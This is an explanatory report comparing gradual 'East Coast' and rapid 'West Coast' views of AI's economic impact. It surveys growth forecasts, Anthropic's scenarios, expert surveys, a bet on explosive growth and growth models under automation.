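# How Fast Will AI Change the Economy? The East Coast and West Coast Views

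## What are the East Coast and West Coast views of AI and the economy?

The East Coast and West Coast views differ on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. The East Coast view is that change will come gradually, over decades, because AI's abilities are uneven, organisations take time to adapt and societies set limits. The West Coast view is that machines will quickly take over most work once AI passes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a system can replace a worker in a whole job rather than only help with parts of it. The names reflect where many advocates work. Economists and policy researchers in Boston, New York and Washington tend to expect gradual change, and people at AI companies around San Francisco tend to expect fast change, though there are many exceptions on both sides.

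Few people in either camp think AI is useless. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions some who do, including the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The camp that Tawil calls "the patient" mostly accepts that AI may raise productivity a good deal, but slowly.

### The two views at their strongest

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is probably the best-known holder of the West Coast view. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", a remark that Thompson (2026), in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, takes as typical of the people who build AI. By February 2026 Amodei was talking of economic growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

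The argument is that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with clear roles, such as loading materials or running the machine. AI has improved within a few years, competes with junior staff in many fields at once and keeps losing its weaknesses, so displaced workers have fewer places to go. A system that can do a whole job also costs less than a person and works at all hours. AI can also help to install itself, whereas people had to build the electricity grid by hand. The journalist Josh Tyrangiel, in conversation with Thompson, credits this last point to the economist Anton Korinek and others.

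The standard statement of the East Coast view is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They expect that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They argue that even when a capable model exists, firms have to redesign jobs and retrain people before they benefit from it. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. The work AI cannot do still has to be done, which limits how much the whole economy can produce.

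Those who hold this view can also cite *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), in which Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has so far had small effects on jobs and overall productivity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both views predict small effects before AI passes the threshold. People who forecast very fast growth "are not making a claim about 2026", as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts it.

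### Where the labels come from

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth at a policy research institute in Washington, draws the coastal contrast most explicitly. His newsletter post of 22 July, *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (Pethokoukis, 2026), contrasts an "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the express train that links Boston, New York and Washington, with a "San Francisco Consensus". The Acela camp is mostly economists at large banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, at government bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office, and at think tanks. They regard AI as an important general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They see no strong evidence that it will soon cause a break in history. The San Francisco camp expects superintelligence, AI well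 beyond human ability, fairly soon. Pethokoukis says he belongs to the Acela camp by both location and opinion.

Pethokoukis coined the Acela label, but "San Francisco Consensus" is older. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, was using it in April 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He then made it the title of an essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary of the essay, most leaders of AI development believe that ever-larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, that superintelligence will arrive within two to five years, and that the benefits to humanity will be unprecedented. None of these beliefs is about how fast output will grow, so a person could accept all three and still expect ordinary growth for a decade.

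The simple contrast between the coasts also predates the July post, and its origin is unknown. In February 2026 Thompson wrote that he had a reputation as an AI booster among East Coast journalists, while AI builders in San Francisco shouted at him (somewhat playfully) for suggesting that AI might be a bubble. By late June Pethokoukis was using the contrast too. The topics listed in the notes to *AI, jobs, and productivity*, a Faster, Please! podcast episode, include why views from "Silicon Valley and the East Coast" differ so sharply.

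### Where geography fails

The guest on that episode, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, works at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. He expects people and machines to work together for several decades and thinks most of his friends there have timelines that are "way too short".

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose model of slow acceleration is among the most careful statements of the East Coast view, are also at Stanford. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their figure of output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Alex Imas works at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, but he and the economist Ben Moll argue that growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. Korinek, whose scenarios include growth as high as 18 percent a year, teaches at the University of Virginia. Korinek does have a West Coast tie through a seat on Anthropic's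 Economic Advisory Council, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

Researchers within the same organisation also disagree. At Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, two researchers compared when they expected milestones such as sustained growth above 5 percent, and their dates differed by factors of two or three. People on one coast also use arguments associated with the other. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a typical West Coast figure, warned at a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco in November 2026 that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. This is an example of institutional friction, meaning delay caused by laws and organisations rather than by the technology, which is a standard East Coast reason for expecting slow change.

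People's views on AI and the economy follow their profession more closely than where they live. The economist Tom Cunningham, whose chart of forecasts appears in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), divides the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Korinek does not fit that division either. The groups also agree on some matters. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and other economists organised a statement, "We Must Act Now", which opens with the claim that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". According to Axios, the signatories included Schmidt as well as Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath, economists with long experience of policymaking.

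### Three questions inside one dispute

The labels fail partly because "How fast will AI change the economy?" combines three questions, and a person can give a West Coast answer to one and an East Coast answer to another.

- **Capability:** how soon can AI do the work?
- **Adoption:** how fast do firms and societies put it to use?
- **Output:** how much more does the economy produce when they do?

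Medical imaging shows why a capable AI system may have little effect on output. AI Frontiers reports that AI already reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists. If so, AI is capable enough for that task, but hospitals still face barriers to adoption, including device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance payment codes. Even if every hospital overcame them, the number of patients treated might barely rise, because nurses and operating theatres would be as scarce as before.

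Suppose AI can do tasks that account for half of the economy's costs, firms use it for a fifth of those tasks, and each use cuts the cost by 30 percent. Productivity then rises by about 3 percent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3). If firms used it for all of those tasks, the gain would be 15 percent. Two people who agree about what AI can do may therefore differ fivefold in their estimates of its effect because they expect different levels of adoption. This rough calculation overstates the gain when tasks depend closely on one another, and understates it if AI also speeds up invention.

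Moll and Imas give the most clearly mixed answers. They call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, but they have doubts about adoption and output. Brynjolfsson emphasizes adoption most, especially complementary investment, which is the spending on new processes and skills that a firm needs before a technology pays off. Jones and Tonetti focus mainly on output. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, starts with capability. Many jobs consist of tasks with no clear measure of success, and he doubts that AI will learn those tasks well. Korinek replies that difficulty is a matter of degree, so AI can progress to harder tasks step by step.

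Other writers divide the dispute differently. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* finds two disagreements behind the forecasts, about capability and diffusion. Tawil combines those two into one and adds another, about how many new jobs AI will create. AI Frontiers treats whether AI can automate innovation as a separate question. That question is important, but it is not separate here because it bears on two of the three questions in this report. AI that speeds up AI research brings capability sooner, and AI that makes discoveries in other fields raises output.

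InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey that offers some evidence about why long-run forecasts differ. Researchers found that most of the spread came from different beliefs about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and the rest from different beliefs about AI's progress. So even if the people surveyed knew when very capable AI would arrive, much of their disagreement would remain.

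### Growth, productivity and the words for them

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise, normally after removing inflation, and it runs at about 2 percent in rich countries. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it as their main measure of technical progress. They cannot observe it directly, so they work it out as what is left over:

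growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of national income, roughly a third. If output grows by 2 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 0.6 percent, TFP grows by 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percent. If a data-centre boom then pushes capital growth to 4.5 percent, output growth rises to 2.5 percent while TFP growth stays at 0.6 percent. An AI building boom can therefore lift GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. Carollo and colleagues describe the United States in mid-2026 in similar terms.

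Automation means moving a task from people to machines, rather than giving people better tools. Software that listens to a consultation and writes up the notes automates one of a doctor's tasks without replacing the doctor. Large-scale automation raises α in the equation because more of the income goes to machines. If α approached 1, growth would hardly depend on the number of workers, and much of the West Coast case rests on that possibility. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes people need to make in how they work to benefit from it. It can take a long time. The telephone was patented in 1876 but, as Thompson notes, did not reach half of American households until the 1940s.

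### A higher level or a higher growth rate

A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) borrows the image of a lightbulb to describe the one-time increase. Productivity rises while the invention spreads, and the extra growth stops when everyone has it.

If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI lifts output to 20 percent above its old path, spread evenly over ten years, growth runs at about 3.9 percent for that decade and then returns to 2 percent. Output stays 20 percent above the old path. If AI instead makes discovery easier and permanently lifts growth from 2 to 3 percent, output is only 10 percent above the old path after ten years. The gap takes almost nineteen years to reach 20 percent, but it reaches 63 percent after fifty. An observer who saw a burst of growth in the early 2030s could not tell from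 it which kind of change was under way.

Confusing a ten-year total with an annual rate can produce large errors. AI Frontiers describes a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu, who projects a productivity gain of 0.71 percent, and Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent. But Acemoglu's figure is a total over ten years, while Korinek's is growth in a single year. On a yearly basis, the difference is more than 200-fold.

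For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate. If output multiplies by L over n years, the rate is L^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
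| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times | 35 years |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 years |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 years |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 years |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same output. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent over the remaining ten for output to double on schedule, and 24.7 percent for output to rise tenfold.

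The arithmetic shows how much growth a forecast implies, but it cannot show that the forecast is wrong. Moll and Imas themselves stress that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits. The arithmetic also helps in interpreting vague statements. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as a doubling every year, which would multiply output by 32,768 over 15 years. Douglas could also have meant a doubling every four or five years, or annual growth of around 16.6 percent.

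## How far apart are the forecasts, and why do they not converge?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth, mostly for 2025 to 2035. Most of the economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and most of those Cunningham calls AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. Over ten years, the lowest figure would leave the economy 1 percent larger than it would have been without AI, while growth of 30 percent a year would make it almost fourteen times its present size.

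### What the numbers measure

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Cunningham's list covers individual economists, such as Acemoglu and Korinek, as well as the bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It also includes GATE, Epoch AI's computer model of the world economy, in which spending on computing power leads to automation.

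| Forecast | Listed figure (% a year) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 | US TFP over ten years |
| ECB | 0.29 | Euro area TFP over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity in the ten years after most firms adopt AI |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP, assuming that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth |
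| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth if machines can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | Growth of world output by 2035 under the model's default settings |

The choice of measure can raise a forecast by half. The OECD's economists expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity (output per unit of labour). Labour productivity rises more because firms also buy more equipment when technology improves. A similar conversion would turn Acemoglu's 0.07 into about 0.1, so the choice of measure explains very little of the gap between his forecast and the highest one.

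A bigger problem is that the two highest figures in the table are not predictions. Korinek and Suh calculated 18 percent growth for one scenario and also modelled a business-as-usual scenario. GATE yields 30 percent, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said at the time that he did not expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

The low forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. The ECB and IMF estimates both apply Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, shares Acemoglu's assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of the tasks that AI could affect. If that percentage is too low, several of the forecasts are too low for the same reason.

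### Anthropic's scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) gives their growth rates as 2.4 percent a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 percent in the "substantial" one and 15.4 percent in the "extreme" one. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet and expects the extreme one to involve AI systems that improve themselves.

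The scenarios differ in how much work AI does. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI performs 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. Output in 2030 is then 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. Unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent in the extreme scenario. The substantial scenario already allows for some delay in adoption. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) explains that AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 in this scenario, but people do not yet use it for all of that work.

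Growth in the extreme scenario probably rises to 15.4 percent only near the end, rather than averaging that rate over the years up to 2030. If the economy would grow by about 2 percent a year without AI, growth of 15.4 percent would open a 32 percent gap in little more than two years.

Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is much closer to this extreme scenario than to the other two. But the scenario is not separate evidence for his view. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind the model, Anthropic's researchers choose Korinek and Suh's scenarios and GATE as the right comparisons for it, and both are already on Cunningham's list. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined". Some insiders go further than Amodei. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay "Situational Awareness", as writing that growth could reach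 30 percent a year or more within a decade. Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5 percent growth over the next 10 to 15 years, well above most of the economists' forecasts in Cunningham's collection.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026, so the answers don't come only from people who chose to publish a forecast. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The researchers paid participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

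Respondents first gave their overall forecasts for the American economy. They then forecast the same quantities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and estimated the chance of each:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
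- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The median forecasts of growth were close together:

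| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5 percent growth is a little optimistic by official standards. Most of the government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison predict growth of around 2 percent for 2025 to 2029. The two available for the late 2040s predict 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

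In the rapid scenario, where machines outperform people at most tasks, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. The economists did expect large changes in work and wealth, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 and the richest tenth of households owning 80 percent of wealth. To explain their modest growth forecasts, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion of AI, but also an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, those who predicted the highest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles.

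The groups are closer than their public debate suggests, partly because the debate features their most outspoken members. Karger and colleagues drew their industry sample at random from research and engineering staff, who may have more ordinary views than their chief executives. Public debate also tends to be about what would happen if AI became extremely capable, which none of the groups thought was the most likely outcome by 2030.

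The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent in the three scenarios. Weighted by each scenario's probability, they average 2.5 percent, the same as the economists' overall forecast. If rapid progress instead meant growth of 15.4 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the average would be only 4.2 percent, because the economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance.

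Some of the agreement may come from the survey itself. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Respondents also saw charts of past growth as they answered, and Karger and colleagues accept that these may have pulled forecasts towards the historical record. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, which the medians don't show.

### Why argument has not closed the gap

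People who start far apart seldom persuade one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 people whom Asterisk describes as AI experts. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median expert at 25 percent. Participants read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. By the end, the median expert was still at 25 percent and the median superforecaster had dropped to 2.5 percent.

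The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments in a way the other side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

Asterisk's August 2026 essay attributes the lack of convergence to weak arguments. Nobody has observed an economy with machines that can do most work, and economic models produce either ordinary or explosive growth (about ten times today's rate) depending on their assumptions. People therefore stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. The essay's author, a sceptic, argued the question for the magazine in 2023, the year of the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*, and hears the same arguments today.

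Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this works:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. An argument with a ratio of 2 would raise a person who starts at 5 percent to 9.5 percent and a person who starts at 25 percent to 40 percent, so both could respond reasonably to the same argument and remain far apart. Moving someone from 5 to 25 percent would take a ratio of more than 6.

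This explanation fits the collaboration better than the tournament. If the arguments were weak, neither group should have changed its forecast much, but the superforecasters halved their estimate. They may have found the case against explosive growth convincing when the experts did not, or other superforecasters may have influenced them. The essay's author also admits that the explanation is partly circular if the only sign of a weak argument is that it fails to persuade.

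Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, instead argues that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". On this account, economists would forecast much faster growth if they expected AI to become as capable as insiders do. The survey tests this fairly directly, because it asked everyone to assume the same capabilities. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same combined probability to moderate or rapid progress, 61 and 62 percent. But their forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, differed by almost two percentage points, which is a disagreement about economics.

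Karger and colleagues reached the same conclusion by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84 percent came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3 percent.

The last figure is weaker evidence against Cunningham's view than it looks. The economists in the survey thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so even large differences over its probability would barely change their forecasts. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent would raise their average forecast from about 2.5 to 2.6 percent. The same doubling matters much more to someone who thinks rapid progress means growth of 15.4 percent, because it would raise their average forecast from 4.2 to 6 percent.

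Two other comparisons support the economic explanation. In the first, a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were similar. In the second, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) put the two groups' forecasts of AI spending and technical progress into an Epoch AI model. The model gave a 66 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 with the superforecasters' inputs and 74 percent with the experts'. These results may not match what the participants believed, but such a small difference in expected AI progress could hardly produce a tenfold difference in their forecasts of explosive growth.

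Most of the disagreement among the people surveyed therefore seems to be about economics. Coey attributes it more specifically to the weight economists give to bottlenecks in production. Cunningham may still be right about the most confident insiders. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some people in the industry expect AI to advance far beyond even the rapid scenario, and the survey cannot show what economists would forecast in that case.

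### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet money against fast growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) contains the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession would not count. Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

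MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. At 4-to-1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent, because a 20 percent chance of gaining $4 balances an 80 percent chance of losing $1. Someone who cares only about the expected payout would take the fast-growth side if they think the chance is above 20 percent and the other side if they think it is below. The odds do not show how far anyone's belief is from 20 percent, so Moll might think the chance is 1 percent or 15 percent.

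The condition is also stricter than many West Coast forecasts. Most of Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent would fall short of it. Anthropic's extreme scenario might too, because GDP growth of 15.4 percent would be about 14.8 percent per person if the population grew by half a percent a year. Moll could win the bet even if the economy grew by 12 percent a year, far above the 4 to 5 percent that he and Imas consider reasonable.

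Money may also be worth less to the winners if growth is explosive. The terms adjust the payments for inflation, but an extra $100,000 matters less to someone who is already much richer. A person who expects fast growth might therefore want better odds than 4 to 1 before betting for personal gain. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

### What interest rates can reveal

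The same reasoning connects growth to interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people grow richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. The yield on an inflation-protected bond is a real rate. If 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded only a few percent, investors as a group could not be confident that explosive growth was about to begin.

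Low rates say much less about whether investors think explosive growth is possible. Suppose they see a probability p that consumption will grow by 15 percent a year for the next n years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. With θ equal to 1, the yearly yield on a bond that pays out after n years is:

yield = ρ − (1/n) × ln[(1 − p) × 1.02^(−n) + p × 1.15^(−n)]

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth raises the yield on a 30-year bond by only about 0.3 percentage points. A 20 percent chance, the break-even figure in the bet, raises it by 0.7 points, and a 50 percent chance by 2.2 points. Certainty would raise it by 12 points. Small probabilities have little effect because investors value the bond mainly for what it pays if growth stays slow, when they will need the money more.

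If investors expected explosive growth to begin only in 15 years, ten-year bonds might show no sign of it. A rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret, since government borrowing, central bank policy or heavy spending on data centres could also cause one. So could fear of a catastrophe, because people who doubt they will be alive in 30 years have little reason to save for that date.

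## Why might automation be fast and broad once AI passes a threshold?

People who expect fast automation often picture a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a firm could employ much as it now employs someone who works from home. The system would use the firm's files and software to finish whole projects, so the firm would not have to redesign the job around it.

If such a system exists, an extra copy costs less than an extra employee, and copies share what they learn, owners can spend the proceeds on more computers and robots, whose work pays for still more. An economy can then build up labour by investing, as it does with factories. This would be new because, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, labour is the one major input that investment cannot increase. No country can use this year's output to produce more experienced engineers next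 year, the way a factory owner can use this year's profits to buy another machine.

### Workers that can be copied

Training an AI system is expensive, but developers pay for it once however many copies they run. They can also copy their best system, whereas employers have to hire people of varying ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), adds that hiring a copy of a proven system is less risky than hiring a stranger. A new copy could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers already go to the trouble of recruiting people, and pay them what Patel puts at more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so they should find AI easier to take on.

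Patel also gives a reason to doubt that copies will share much, which is that they learn little at work. He still hires people for tasks that involve only text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. AI does "a seven-out-of-ten job" and, unlike an employee, does not improve over months of feedback.

Amodei replied that AI may not need to learn as people do. A model can take in a company's entire codebase at once, while a new programmer might need six months to understand it. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is already written down. Amodei thought there was a good chance that developers would solve longer-term learning within a year or two, but he expected AI to earn trillions of dollars even without it.

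### Most of a job and all of it

If AI does a share *a* of a job instantly and for free, and a person does the rest, that person can do 1/(1 − *a*) times as much work. That is twice as much when AI does half the job, ten times as much at 90 percent, and a hundred times as much at 99 percent. Total output still depends on how many people there are until AI does the whole job.

In May, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He credited Imas and Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo. He had earlier described to Patel the stages of automation for software engineers. AI first writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it. It then does 90 percent of engineers' other tasks, such as testing, and eventually everything they do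 today. Even then, engineers might find new work managing AI systems. Amodei expects demand for them to fall by 90 percent only at a later stage.

Much of the gain in output could come before AI passes the threshold, so output need not jump at that point. Automating the first 90 percent of the work multiplies each person's output by ten, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten again. Firms' reason for employing people changes more abruptly, because the person a firm needed to complete the work now competes with a machine that can do the same job.

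In the West Coast view, most remote jobs draw on the same abilities, so improving one general AI system could affect many of them together. This is a reply to the objection that different jobs would pass the threshold at different times, which would spread out the effect on the economy. When Patel asked about video editing, Amodei said that an AI system with full control of a computer could watch previous episodes, read viewers' reactions, ask the staff questions and then edit the film. The same ability would be useful in accounting or customer service. Amodei said that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter.

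Amodei calls AI well past the threshold a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines this "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. The word "country" refers to the great many copies there would be. In the interview with Patel, he said that this did not exist yet, but gave a 90 percent chance that it would within ten years and a roughly even chance that it would within one to three.

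Few jobs require a Nobel laureate's intelligence, but many require other abilities, such as remembering instructions from week to week. An outstanding chemist who couldn't do this would make a poor office manager. AI could therefore reach genius level in many fields and still be unable to take over some ordinary jobs.

AI does not have to do every kind of work to pass the threshold. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output grows in line with computing power, even if people still do some of the supplementary work. This threshold is lower than complete automation, but it is still high. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe AI as the latest form of automation, a process at least 200 years old, which so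 far has always left essential work for people.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = B × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, B is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income. If α is a third, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, because each worker now has more machines than they can use well. As capital accumulates, more and more investment goes on replacing what wears out. Growth in output per person eventually stops unless technology improves.

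If machines also supply the labour, investment can double K and L together, and output doubles too. Counting the AI workers as part of capital, the equation becomes

Y = AK

Here A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, so it is not the same as TFP. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK, which equals (sA − δ)K. Output grows at the same rate:

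growth = sA − δ

If capital is worth three years' output, as it roughly is in rich countries today, A is one third. The table shows growth rates for two values of A and two of s, assuming depreciation of 5 percent a year.

| Share of output invested | Capital worth three years' output | Capital worth one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 45% |

A fully automated economy could therefore grow at only 3.3 percent a year, or at 45 percent, doubling in less than two years. With full automation, the number of workers no longer limits growth, but how fast output grows still depends on what the machines cost and how much people invest.

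Growth of 45 percent would require one year's output to be enough to build everything that produces it, including power stations, robots, factories and data centres. Machines would have to be far cheaper than today's or produce far more, perhaps by running day and night. People would also have to invest half of output, about twice the usual share in rich countries. Builders would need to find sites, materials and electricity for everything they built.

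It is unclear whether people who expected to be rich soon would save that much, although Erdil and Besiroglu note that automation could shift income towards wealthy people, who save a larger share of it. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, growth is either 11.7 percent or 2.2 percent a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

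### The case that Erdil and Besiroglu made in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at Epoch AI, asked whether AI that can replace workers across the economy would raise world growth to 30 percent a year. They found three ways it might.

One way AI could accelerate growth is through new ideas. More AI workers produce more inventions, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so doubling the inputs can more than double output. Growth then keeps speeding up. But ideas also become harder to find, which counteracts this acceleration. Using a published estimate of how much harder, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates if doubling all physical inputs would raise output by more than about 60 percent without any new ideas.

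Another is the sheer number of AI workers, even if technology stands still. By one estimate, the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu used this to calculate that this much computing cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, growth reaches 30 percent if people invest a fifth of output. This implies an A of 1.5, or capital worth only eight months' output, which is even more favourable than the 45 percent case above.

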